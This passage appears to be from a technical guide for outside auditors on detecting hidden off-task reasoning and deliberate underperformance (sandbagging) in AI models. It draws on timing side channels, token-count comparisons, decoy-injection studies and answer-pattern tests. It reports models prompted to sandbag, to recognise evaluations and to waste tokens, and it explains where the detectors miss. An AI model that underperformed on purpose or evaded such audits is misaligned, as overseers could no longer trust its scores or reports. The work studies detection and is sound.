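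Caching mostly affects how long the model takes to read the prompt. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the model can start writing sooner. An auditor who calibrates by repeating one long prompt may therefore underestimate the reading time for a new one.

Switching models can invalidate the calibration. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) used response times to estimate a model's number of layers and total size, both of which affect speed. Lin and colleagues found gateways that silently substituted one model for another. A customer of such a gateway could mistake a slower model for one that was reasoning more.

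Tool calls add waiting time during which the model writes nothing. If the tool runs on the customer's own system, the customer can log when it starts and ends and subtract that time from the total. If the provider runs it, as with a built-in web search, the customer may not know how long the search took.

Finally, the provider decides when to send the reply. Hoque and colleagues treat anything the provider generates as open to manipulation, and a response's arrival time belongs in that category even though the auditor measures it. A provider that overstated a token count could delay the response until the time matched the count.

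Random delays are less of a problem, because an auditor can average over many requests. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examined delays meant to stop one customer from detecting that another's prompt was in the cache. The delays had to grow with the number of simultaneous requests the observer could time. The paper's proof doesn't cover every pattern, and it is still an open question whether a provider could do better by shifting all its responses by a common amount.

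### What researchers have recovered from timing and traffic

Security researchers have used timing and message sizes to learn about conversations they could not read. In most of these studies, the attacker is an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, who can see the timing and size of each encrypted packet. An auditor already has the visible text, so these signals are useful here only if they reveal something about the hidden reasoning.

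McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to pick out conversations about whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. Random extra spaces in the prompts limited the effect of caching. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the intervals between packets, then tested them on 20 wordings not used in training.

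The classifiers were scored by AUPRC, which summarizes how precision (the share of flags that are correct) holds up as recall rises. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. McDonald and Bar Or write that all 17 were above 98%, but four are slightly below that in their results table. They also projected perfect precision for 17 models at low recall, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. Their 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to establish this, because a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would reduce precision at 5% recall to about 5%.

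Most of the information came from packet sizes. Classifiers that used only the intervals between packets averaged about 70%, where random guessing would score about 50%. The most relevant result for an auditor is the one for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model that hid its trace. The best classifier scored 98.9% from packet sizes alone but only 64.6% from intervals alone. Those packets contained the visible answer, so the high score is not evidence that anyone could identify the subject of the hidden reasoning.

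Providers can weaken these signals. Adding text of random length to each packet reduced the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%, and OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted this defense. Some services also send many tokens at once. Gemini 1.5 Flash sends about 55, and the best score on it was 83.5%. Sending tokens in groups this large would also make it harder for an auditor to measure speed, because a 400-token answer would arrive in seven or eight pieces.

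*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tries to reconstruct the conversation from its network traffic. The researchers collected about 10,000 conversations from a medical dataset and about 10,000 from a legal one, together with the traffic they produced. A classifier trained on this data identified the topic with about 90% accuracy. Language models then used similar recorded conversations to propose text that fitted the traffic from a new conversation. On average, the system recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation. The applications ran on models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which do not write a hidden trace, and the method matches the traffic of the visible answer. Even for visible answers, different conversations can produce identical traffic, so a plausible reconstruction may be wrong.

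Traffic may be more useful for noticing a change of model. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with 10 open models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of prompt, out of six, with 76.7%. They ran all the models on their own server and trained the classifier on examples of each, so an auditor shouldn't expect the same accuracy with an unfamiliar model on a busy commercial service. They caution that their timing data can't separate token generation time from the effects of the server and how it groups text into packets.

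Song, Cao and colleagues (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, November 2026) estimated the length of a model's output without seeing any of its traffic. They used a server where two customers have separate chips but share the main memory. One customer's memory reads slow down slightly while the other's model is writing, and the length of the slowdown indicates the length of the output. When the researchers set the output lengths, their estimates put the outputs in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model could stop by itself.

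Those figures count only the runs in which the researchers could tell where each output began and ended, which was six of nine on the three larger models. Requests a second or less apart looked like one request, and on a production serving system the method did no better than chance at detecting whether the model was active. An outside customer of OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't normally share a server in this way, so the method isn't practical for an auditor.

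Song and colleagues could sometimes also infer that a model had refused a request, because its refusals were shorter than its answers. This failed completely on Mistral-7B, which usually answered the prompts meant to provoke a refusal. The signal was always length, which revealed something about content only where the two were correlated.

None of these experiments isolates the length of a hidden trace. An eavesdropper may not be able to tell where the trace ends, since *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that encrypted traffic alone does not separate the reasoning phase from the answer phase. A customer, however, can see where the answer starts.

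### Reading a mismatch

When the clock and the reported count disagree, the direction of the mismatch matters.

| Elapsed time | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Much too short for the count | Inflated count, faster service tier, faster model, highly predictable text |
| About right | True count, or a false count with a matching delay |
| Much too long for the count | Queue, heavy load, tool call, slower model, deliberate delay, unreported tokens |

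A response that arrives too soon is stronger evidence than one that arrives too late, because it has fewer innocent explanations and the auditor can check some of them. In the invented example, the auditor could confirm the service tier and check whether the visible text also arrived at about 190 tokens per second. If it arrived at 80 tokens per second, the reported 9,000 tokens would be very hard to explain. Several such responses would justify asking the provider to explain its figures or agree to one of the stronger provider-side audits.

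A slow response is harder to interpret, although an auditor would expect one if a provider had left hidden work out of the count. Suppose the 50-second response came with a report of only 500 hidden tokens. Together with the answer and the overhead, those account for about 12 seconds and leave 38 unexplained. A queue could easily cause one such delay. The auditor could repeatedly send ordinary requests at the same moments as the suspicious ones, and if only the suspicious ones were consistently slow, server load would be an unlikely cause. A slower model or an undisclosed tool call could still explain the pattern.

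Timing can support a claim that a reported length is far off, but it can't show what the reasoning was about or what it was for. At 80 tokens per second, the 6,000 tokens of chess in the earlier date-formatting example would take 75 seconds, and so would 6,000 tokens of rechecking the dates. Hidden computation that produces no tokens may add almost no time.

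## Looking for off-task work in token counts

To find off-task work in a token count, an auditor has to know how many hidden tokens the same request normally takes. The auditor can send the request many times without the suspected cause of the off-task work, then the same number of times with it. If a model seems to work on chess while it reformats dates, the suspected cause might be an attached document that contains a chess problem. The difference between the two average token counts is an estimate of the off-task work.

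This comparison works even if all the provider's counts are wrong by the same percentage. The traces recovered in August 2026 also suggest that the large providers' counts are roughly accurate.

### Setting up the comparison

The two sets of requests should match in everything except the suspected cause. They should use the same dated model version, effort setting, tools and output limit, and each request should start a new conversation so that no encrypted reasoning carries over. The auditor should also alternate between the two sets. If one ran on Monday and the other on Friday, an unannounced update in between could look like off-task work.

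Providers don't always apply the effort setting a customer requests. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of system prompts, requested minimal thinking, but the provider kept returning reasoning tokens. An auditor should therefore check that token counts change with the setting before relying on it.

A model often gives different responses to the same request, even with identical settings. *RCCM* (2026) repeated an earlier set of requests twice, with the same random seed and the temperature (which controls randomness) at zero. Of the 960 new responses, only 230 had the same text as the original, although 882 were still right or wrong as before. Small differences early on can have a large effect on length. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that changing the first token of a trace substantially altered the length of the remaining reasoning, even when the text between that token and the remaining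 reasoning stayed the same.

The auditor therefore has to average over many runs. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave three open models 160 short puzzles, each asking which of two events better explained a story, and had each model attempt every puzzle 10 or 25 times. At the recommended temperatures, one standard deviation in trace length corresponded to a factor of about 1.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Reducing the standard error of the average trace length to roughly 10% took between 5 and 18 runs. Setting the temperature to zero made the problem worse, because the models sometimes got stuck in loops and produced very long traces.

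Token counts vary more when models use tools over many steps. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming tasks. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Most of these tokens are input, because the agent rereads its growing history at every step. The totals therefore overstate how much the reasoning itself varies, and anyone auditing an agent should compare reasoning tokens separately.

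### How many runs it takes

Suppose, in an invented example, that the hidden reasoning for a request averages 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,500, and that side work adds 600. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the side work, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of runs needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1,500² / 600² ≈ 98

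where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, the hidden reasoning in all 196 runs would cost about $34.

A single long run is weak evidence of side work. If the counts follow a bell curve, a random run with side work is longer than a random one without it only 61% of the time (an AUC of 0.61). The number of runs the auditor needs also rises steeply as the side work gets smaller, and detecting 200 extra tokens would take about 880 runs per arm. The 6,000 tokens of chess in the earlier example are four standard deviations, so a handful of runs would be enough to detect them.

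Real token counts don't follow a bell curve, because a few runs are extremely long. Comparing the logarithms of the counts reduces the influence of those runs and measures the side work as a percentage, here 15%. With the variation Arthur measured, the same formula gives about 32 runs per arm for DeepSeek-R1, 63 for Qwen3-32B and 142 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the invented 98 is realistic.

An auditor who suspects several documents needs more runs. If 20 documents might be causing the side work and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, a false alarm is likely even if all 20 are harmless. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests makes a false alarm unlikely, but raises the number of runs needed per arm from 98 to about 187.

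More runs don't help if the model does the side work on every request, because both arms would then contain the same 600 extra tokens and the difference between them would average zero. The same happens if the auditor can't remove the cause, such as an instruction the provider adds to every prompt. To detect this kind of side work, the auditor would need another standard for how long the reasoning should be, such as the length of another model's reasoning or the difficulty of the task.

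### Why other models and tasks make poor baselines

Models differ enormously in how much they write. In Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, a study of hidden reasoning in four commercial models, the average number of hidden tokens at high effort was:

| Model | Competition math | Humanity's Last Exam | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,903 | 2,313 | 1,962 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5,526 | 3,293 | 4,058 |
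| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24,087 | 5,385 | 14,849 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27,846 | 10,604 | 25,128 |

On the math problems, Sonnet 5 used nearly ten times as many hidden tokens as Astra and solved fewer of them (77.5% against 97.5%). An auditor who took Astra as the standard would count about 25,000 surplus tokens in an ordinary Sonnet 5 trace. The ratio between the two models also isn't stable, since it falls to less than five on a non-math sample of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

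Luo and colleagues also had the models write out reasoning that customers could read, and mapped each solution as a tree. Astra's trees had a median of 27 nodes and Sonnet 5's had 136, though the trees were about equally deep. Astra tried fewer alternatives and didn't write out routine steps. This written reasoning may not match the models' hidden traces, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, but the hidden token counts differ in the same direction.

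Side work is easier to detect in a model that writes little. An extra 600 tokens would add 21% to Astra's average math trace but 2% to Sonnet 5's. If the standard deviation were about 30% of the average length for both models, the auditor would need around 40 runs per arm for Astra and 3,100 for Sonnet 5. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because a concise model would probably do the side work in fewer tokens too.

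The effort setting changes the baseline by different amounts in different models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Luo and colleagues measured averages of 1,599, 3,403 and 5,526 tokens on the math problems at low, medium and high effort. But in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) found almost no change on simple arithmetic in two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They suggest that training determines how much these models write, up to a limit set by the effort level. An auditor therefore can't use a fixed multiplier to convert a medium-effort baseline to high effort.

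Harder tasks generally take more tokens. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), models averaged roughly 4,000 to 11,000 output tokens on trivial puzzles, depending on the model, and 20,000 to 61,000 on hard ones. They still got most of the hard puzzles wrong, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. A very long trace may therefore just mean that the model was failing at the task.

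The time people take to solve a problem could in principle provide an independent measure of its difficulty. Hu and Wang summarize a 2025 experiment by de Varda and colleagues that compared people's times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces on seven kinds of task. The correlation was 0.97 across kinds of task, but averaged only 0.57 across problems of the same kind. According to MIT News, arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and the ARC visual puzzles were the most demanding. Human time therefore predicts well which kinds of task need long traces, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in trace length within each kind.

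Later studies found similar or weaker links. Correlations in Arthur's study ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models, after controlling for puzzle length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends the comparison to dilemmas about content moderation. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general match between the models' token counts and people's response times. In Bai and colleagues' study of programming tasks, 6.7% of the tasks that experts thought would take under 15 minutes needed more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

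In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) dispute that these correlations show a causal link. Hu and Wang report long traces even for "2 + 2", which suggests that some of the length is just habit. An auditor could make predictions from a correlation without knowing its cause, but these correlations are too weak to reveal a few hundred extra tokens. Even the predictor that Wang and colleagues trained for this purpose was often far off on individual requests. The best baseline is still the same model's token count on the same request.

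### When side work is large

Counting tokens works best when the off-task work uses many more tokens than the task and the auditor can remove whatever causes it. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) created such cases by planting decoy problems in text that a model would read while answering a question. The decoys were meant to waste tokens without making the answer worse.

On 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the decoys raised the average hidden token count for OpenAI's o1 from 160 to 7,440, a factor of 46. The model answered every question correctly with and without the decoys, and its visible answers grew only from about 30 to 40 tokens. An observer could have detected the extra work from the token count of a single run, but not from the answers alone.

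The increase was usually smaller when the original task took more reasoning. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-5's average rose from 560 to 3,610 tokens, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 84% to 80%. Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 hidden tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

These results are a favorable case for detection, because Kumar and colleagues chose the decoys to use as many tokens as possible. They also had the same questions without the decoys, which is the comparison an auditor needs. A side task that someone wanted to hide could use far fewer tokens. In a version of the test with altered images, Claude Sonnet 5's hidden reasoning rose from about 1,200 to 1,800 tokens. The invented example also had 600 extra tokens, but the increase is easier to detect here because it is half the original length.

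Hidden token counts can also miss side work that shows up in the output. When the decoys were in program code, the hidden count for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose only from 225 to 253 tokens, but its output more than doubled, from 2,495 to 5,314. Kumar and colleagues found that agents were creating extra files to solve the decoys. An auditor who tracked only hidden reasoning would have seen a 12% increase and might have put it down to chance. The total output and the list of files the agent created would have been more useful evidence in this case.

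### Innocent reasons for a long trace

A reliable increase in the token count shows that something made the model write more, but the extra text may still be on-task, because models often write far more than they need to reach an answer.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of four open models' reasoning on math problems was unnecessary. They cut each correct trace short at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and noted the earliest point at which it answered correctly. On average, the model could do without the last 61% to 93% of its steps, depending on the model and the problem set. Even on the hardest problems, the figure was between 46% and 85%.

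Much of this surplus is rechecking, restating the problem and going back to try another approach. It looks redundant only in hindsight, because a model that has found the right answer may still have good reason to check it. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, answered from the shortened traces, the surplus was only 31% to 60%. By either measure, it is normal for a trace to be twice as long as the answer required.

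Zhai and colleagues attribute the surplus to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. One more check might help and carries no penalty, so this training doesn't teach the model to stop checking.

Ambiguity can add even more. According to *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), responses to questions missing an essential fact were two to four times as long as responses to well-defined questions. The models often noticed the problem early but kept returning to the question and guessing what the user meant. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports longer reasoning when the prompt stressed that the task was important, and *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that how a user specifies a programming task can substantially change its cost.

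Models also spend tokens deciding whether they should answer at all. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes safety training that teaches models to identify the relevant policies and reason about them before responding. This reasoning may leave no sign in the answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the test set, got the same outcome with reasoning as without it. A document that mentions poisons could therefore make the trace longer even if the model answers the user's question normally.

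An auditor can test some of these explanations with control prompts, which contain the innocent feature but not the suspected cause. In this invented example, the auditor suspects that a document about pesticides contains a side task, and runs each version of the request 98 times:

| Version of the request | Average hidden tokens |
|---|---|
| No document | 4,000 |
| Suspected document | 4,600 |
| Document of the same length on gardening | 4,050 |
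| Harmless document on pesticides | 4,550 |

The harmless pesticide document produces almost all of the 600-token increase between the first two rows, so comparing only those rows would mistake most of it for side work. The gardening document produces little of the increase, so extra reading isn't the main cause. The subject probably makes the model think about safety policies. A small side task is still possible, because with a standard deviation of 1,500, the remaining difference of 50 tokens has a 95% margin of error of about 420 either way.

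If the harmless pesticide document had averaged 4,050 tokens instead, the subject would not explain the surplus, and the auditor would have a better reason to suspect a side task. The auditor would then remove parts of the document with the surplus to find which passage caused it. That passage might contain planted instructions, which need separate tests.

Control prompts have to resemble the suspected text closely, because seemingly minor features can matter. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when the prompt presented one choice as the default. The researchers suggest that the model may have been reasoning about the nudge. If the control prompt had left out the default, the extra cost would have looked like a large amount of unexplained work.

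Neither this method nor response time can separate some explanations. If a confusing passage makes the model recheck its dates, removing the passage shortens the trace, just as removing a chess problem would.

### When the total stays the same

All these tests assume that side work makes the trace longer, but it might instead replace part of the reasoning about the user's task. If a model spends 600 tokens on chess and 600 fewer on the dates, its total is still 4,000, and the difference between the arms is zero.

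Off-task work could replace some of the task reasoning without raising the token count. This could happen if the trace reaches a length limit, because any side work then leaves less room for the task. It could also happen without a limit if the model rechecks its work less than usual. Zhai and colleagues' results suggest that traces often contain many tokens the task doesn't need. If 70% of a 4,000-token trace is surplus, the model could use 600 of those 2,800 tokens for side work and still get the right answer.

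None of these studies shows a model making such a trade. Training without a length penalty would do little to encourage a model to offset side work by cutting something else. A length penalty, which Zhai and colleagues recommend as a remedy for overlong reasoning, would encourage this. But it would also reduce the surplus reasoning, so side work would be more likely to replace reasoning the model needed.

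If off-task work replaced useful reasoning, the auditor could look for worse answers instead of longer traces, but this takes even more data. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, again with 80% power at the 5% level, the auditor would need about 680 questions in each arm. If the off-task work replaced only surplus checks, accuracy might not fall at all.

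## Testing answers for deliberate underperformance

Worse answers are also the main sign of sandbagging, but the auditor has to tell deliberate mistakes from ignorance. Some tests need little more than an answer key. Others rely on assumptions about how a model answers when it really doesn't know, or work only if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

In nearly all experiments on these tests, researchers got models to sandbag by telling them to do badly. The researchers therefore knew which answers were dishonest, but a model that learned during training to underperform may leave different traces. When the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a blind trial with models trained to sandbag, black-box methods largely failed.

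### Scores below chance

The test with the fewest assumptions comes from psychology, where clinicians use it on people who may be feigning memory loss or poor eyesight. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains that the examinee repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which is correct. A person with a real impairment guesses and gets about half right, while a person who is feigning tends to avoid the correct option and gets fewer than half right. Scoring below half over many questions takes knowledge of the correct answers.

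The chance that a guesser gets k or fewer right out of n questions is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n, and p is the chance of guessing one question correctly. On 100 two-option questions, a guesser scores 40 or lower nearly 3% of the time, but 35 or lower only about 0.2% of the time. A model that scored 35 would almost certainly have had some information about the right answers.

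The test catches only models that score below chance. In the earlier chemistry example, a model answered 20 of 50 questions correctly when it could have answered 44. If each question had four options, guessing would give 12 or 13, so a score of 20 wouldn't look suspicious. Orthey and colleagues say that many people who feign an impairment also escape detection, because they deliberately answer at random. Cacioli (2026) adds in *Below-Chance Blindness* that below-chance scores are rare even among people who feign, and that clinicians get most of their detection power by combining several tests.

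In April 2026, Cacioli tried the method on three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). Cacioli preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the pass mark before collecting any data. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four kinds of instruction, which made 24,000 answers across the three models. Every question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. In the main condition, the prompt told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker.

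The pass mark was a score significantly below chance in at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. None fell below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction and gave their usual answer to 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama's scores dropped only towards chance, because it began to favor certain answer letters regardless of which answers they stood for.

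Cacioli also told the models to pick the option they thought least likely to be correct. Qwen and Phi then scored below 10% in seven of their eight subject tests, and Qwen got 2.4% in economics. Both models could therefore identify the right answer and avoid it, but they didn't do so when told to underperform.

This result may not apply to current commercial models. Cacioli's models had to reply with a single letter without reasoning first, while a reasoning model could find the right answer in its hidden trace before choosing a wrong one. Larger models also seem to follow instructions to underperform better. In *AI sandbagging w inspect*, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell sharply on the benchmark it was prompted to sandbag and barely fell on two control benchmarks. This shows that the model can underperform selectively on request, although a score can fall sharply and still be above chance.

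A below-chance score can also have innocent causes. The answer key may contain errors, or the questions may target popular false beliefs, as in the benchmark TruthfulQA. A model that held those beliefs could score below chance without knowing the right answers. A preference for one letter can also lower the score. If option A is correct on 35 of 100 two-option questions, a model that always picks A scores 35. Shuffling the options separately for each question rules out letter preference as an explanation, but not the other two.

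### Patterns in position and difficulty

Llama's preference for certain letters could itself be a sign of sandbagging. To measure it, Cacioli used normalized entropy, which describes how evenly a model spreads its answers over the available positions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 10

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at position i, and 10 is the number of options. The value is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. A model that used only five letters, equally often, would score 0.70.

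A model told to underperform might favour certain letters only because of the answers the benchmark's writers placed at them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tests this by rotating the options so that each letter stands for a different answer. Told to underperform, Llama-3-8B chose E about half the time both before the rotation (51.2%) and after it (49.9%). It got 72.1% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E, nearly twice its normal score of 38.0%, but only 4.3% when the correct answer was at A.

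The preference was much less reliable for individual questions. Cacioli had predicted that the model would pick the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of them, but it did so on only 37.3%. An auditor might be able to tell from the totals that something is wrong with a set of answers, but not which ones the model got wrong on purpose.

Cacioli's *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) added a second measure, the difficulty-accuracy correlation. This is the rank correlation between how hard each question is and whether the model answers it correctly under suspicious conditions. It should be clearly negative, because models usually get fewer of the hard questions right. A value near zero suggests that the answers depend little on the questions.

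Cacioli gave two Llama models the same 2,000 questions with an honest instruction and with six that discouraged good answers. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Instruction | Correct | Entropy | Difficulty-accuracy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 38.4% | 0.971 | |
| Vague hostile instruction | 29.9% | 0.922 | −0.569 |
| Deliberately underperform | 21.7% | 0.696 | −0.371 |
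| Imitate a weaker model | 14.2% | 0.530 | −0.180 |
| Give wrong answers | 13.5% | 0.859 | −0.116 |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 0.006 | +0.069 |
| Pick the least likely option | 16.9% | 0.803 | −0.168 |

The instruction to underperform reduced entropy from 0.971 to 0.696, roughly as if the model had stopped using half the letters. The size of the drop varied between trials, and the first trial found 0.793 for the same model and questions. The model apparently couldn't follow the two-step instruction to find the right answer and then avoid it at all. It answered "I" 99.9% of the time, the same letter it gave when the prompt contained no question.

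Cacioli then turned the two measures into screens. One flagged a set of answers if their entropy was below 0.90 and more than 40% of them were the same letter. The other flagged a set if the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.05. For each model, the screens gave the same result for three of the six instructions.

For Llama-3-8B, the two screens agreed only when neither flagged anything, which happened three times. The correlation screen missed all six instructions on this model and caught one of the six on Llama-3.1-8B. Cacioli concludes that the screens measure partly independent things, because a model can favor one letter and still respond to the content of the questions. That seems right, but it also means the correlation screen is a poor detector of sandbagging. The vague instruction reduced Llama-3-8B's score by 8.5 points, and neither screen flagged it.

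The correlation screen also depends on a reliable measure of difficulty. Cacioli took it from the model's answers under the honest instruction, but an outside auditor may not have those answers. If a commercial model always sandbags on a subject, its normal answers already reflect the sandbagging, and the auditor would have to estimate difficulty from other models.

An uneven spread of letters is common in honest models too. Phi chose J for 18.8% of its answers without being told to do badly. Each Llama model gave a single letter every time when the prompt contained only formatting instructions, so a software fault that removed the question text would reduce entropy to zero. Cacioli says the false-positive rate is unknown, because other high-pressure prompts might have the same effect. A more capable model might also choose its wrong answers by content and leave no pattern in the letters.

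### How improbable a pattern of answers is

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, make fuller use of difficulty. Item response theory is a statistical method for analyzing exams, and it gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

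For example, take a model with an ability of 0 and two questions with a = 1.5, one easy (b = −2) and one hard (b = 2). The model should get the easy one right about 95% of the time and the hard one about 5% of the time. The chance that it passes the easy question and fails the hard one is 91%. The chance of the opposite result is 0.2%, although the score is one out of two either way. The person-fit statistic extends this to a whole test:

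l_z = (L − expected L) / standard deviation of L

L is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the model's answers. A very low l_z means the pattern of answers is improbable for a model of that ability, whatever its total score.

The researchers tried this on 196 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that counts refusing a harmful request as the right answer. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the false behavior raised the models' scores and concealed their usual willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers then set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. The same statistics could be used on feigned ignorance, but this experiment is only indirect evidence that they would work.

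| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| On every request | 35% |

Person-fit missed most models that were cautious throughout, because they resembled ordinary models with a different level of ability. To catch them, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and compared the result with an earlier estimate. This caught 84% of the uniformly cautious models, and the two tests together caught between 94% and 97% in every scenario. Either test can raise a false alarm, so their combined false-positive rate must be at least 10%, the rate for person-fit alone.

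The earlier estimate must come from before the model began to hold back. A change in ability can also have ordinary explanations, such as a model update or a new system prompt, and the researchers use the same comparison to detect services that have swapped one model for another. Uneven training can cause poor person-fit, because a model that knows one field unusually well and another poorly will pass some hard questions and fail some easy ones.

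### Asking the same question several ways

*Same Question, Different Lies* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2026) introduced cross-context consistency, or C³, which compares a model's answers when an auditor rewords a question. Lin and colleagues argue that a model that lacks some knowledge should fail in much the same way each time. A capable model that is pretending has to choose how to appear weak, and its choices may not match from one wording to the next. The method doesn't need questions with fixed options or known difficulty.

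The auditor sends several paraphrases of each question and runs the answers through an embedding model, as CoIn does with blocks of a trace. The difference between two answers with embeddings u and v is their cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The distance between two answers is close to 0 when they mean nearly the same thing and much larger when they are unrelated. The C³ score is the average distance, and a high score is grounds for suspicion.

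In an invented example, an auditor asks a model in three ways which enzyme unwinds DNA before a cell copies it. The correct answer is helicase. A model with a genuine misconception answers "polymerase" every time, in slightly different sentences, and the distances between its three answers are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08, an average of about 0.06. A model pretending not to know answers "polymerase", then "ligase", then that scientists aren't sure. Its distances are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.55, which average 0.45. One question is weak evidence, so the auditor would average over a set of questions.

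C³ needs no training data and no examples of sandbagging. But the auditor still has to decide what score is high enough to suggest sandbagging, which requires some idea of how consistent an honest model would be on the same questions.

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested C³ on models they had told or trained to sandbag, and found that it worked in cases where other black-box methods failed. In a companion paper, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, C³ achieved 67% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. A flag would therefore be useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 13, but the method still missed a third of the sandbagging. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* describes the problem as open.

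The assumption about real ignorance is questionable. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes another method called C3, which treats an unstable answer as a sign of weak support in the model. Across six benchmarks and 16 main models, answers that stayed the same in different contexts were more likely to be correct. If unstable answers do reflect weak support, an honest model that is guessing could get a high C³ score and be mistaken for one that is sandbagging.

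The two views are compatible if some wrong answers come from firm misconceptions, which a model would repeat, and others come from guesses, which might vary each time. An auditor could therefore check which questions get inconsistent answers. A model that is honestly guessing should be inconsistent mainly on hard questions, so inconsistency on questions that comparable models usually answer correctly would be more suspicious.

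Other innocent variation comes from the prompts and chance. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) report that irrelevant text in a prompt can flip individual answers without the change showing in overall accuracy. A paraphrase may also alter a question's meaning slightly. Models often word their answers differently even when the prompt is identical, so the auditor should also send one wording several times. Only inconsistency beyond this ordinary variation counts as evidence.

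### Comparing formal and casual questions

A model that sandbags only on evaluations has to recognize them. An auditor can try to exploit this by asking the same questions both as exam questions and as an ordinary user might put them, then comparing the model's accuracy on the two versions.

An experiment on biosecurity knowledge used 200 questions rewritten from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The casual versions had informal spelling, punctuation and phrasing. Both versions asked for a free-text answer because, in early trials, the models took even a casual question for a test if it listed answer options.

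Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the formal and casual versions of the questions, first normally and then under a hidden instruction to give wrong answers whenever a question looked like a laboratory's assessment. With this instruction, all three scored more than 50 percentage points lower on the formal questions than on the casual ones. Without it, the gap was negligible by comparison. In a final run, a line above each casual question identified it as part of an evaluation, and accuracy dropped by at least 50 points. The models had therefore been following the instruction but usually hadn't recognized the casual questions as a test.

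The gap is large mainly because the prompt told the models to do what the test is designed to detect. The experiment shows that these models can tell the two kinds of question apart and can fail on request. It is not evidence that any model does this without being told, and a model that held back on only a few questions would leave a much smaller gap. The accuracy figures also exclude refusals, so if a model refused different questions in the two versions, its scores would cover different sets of questions.

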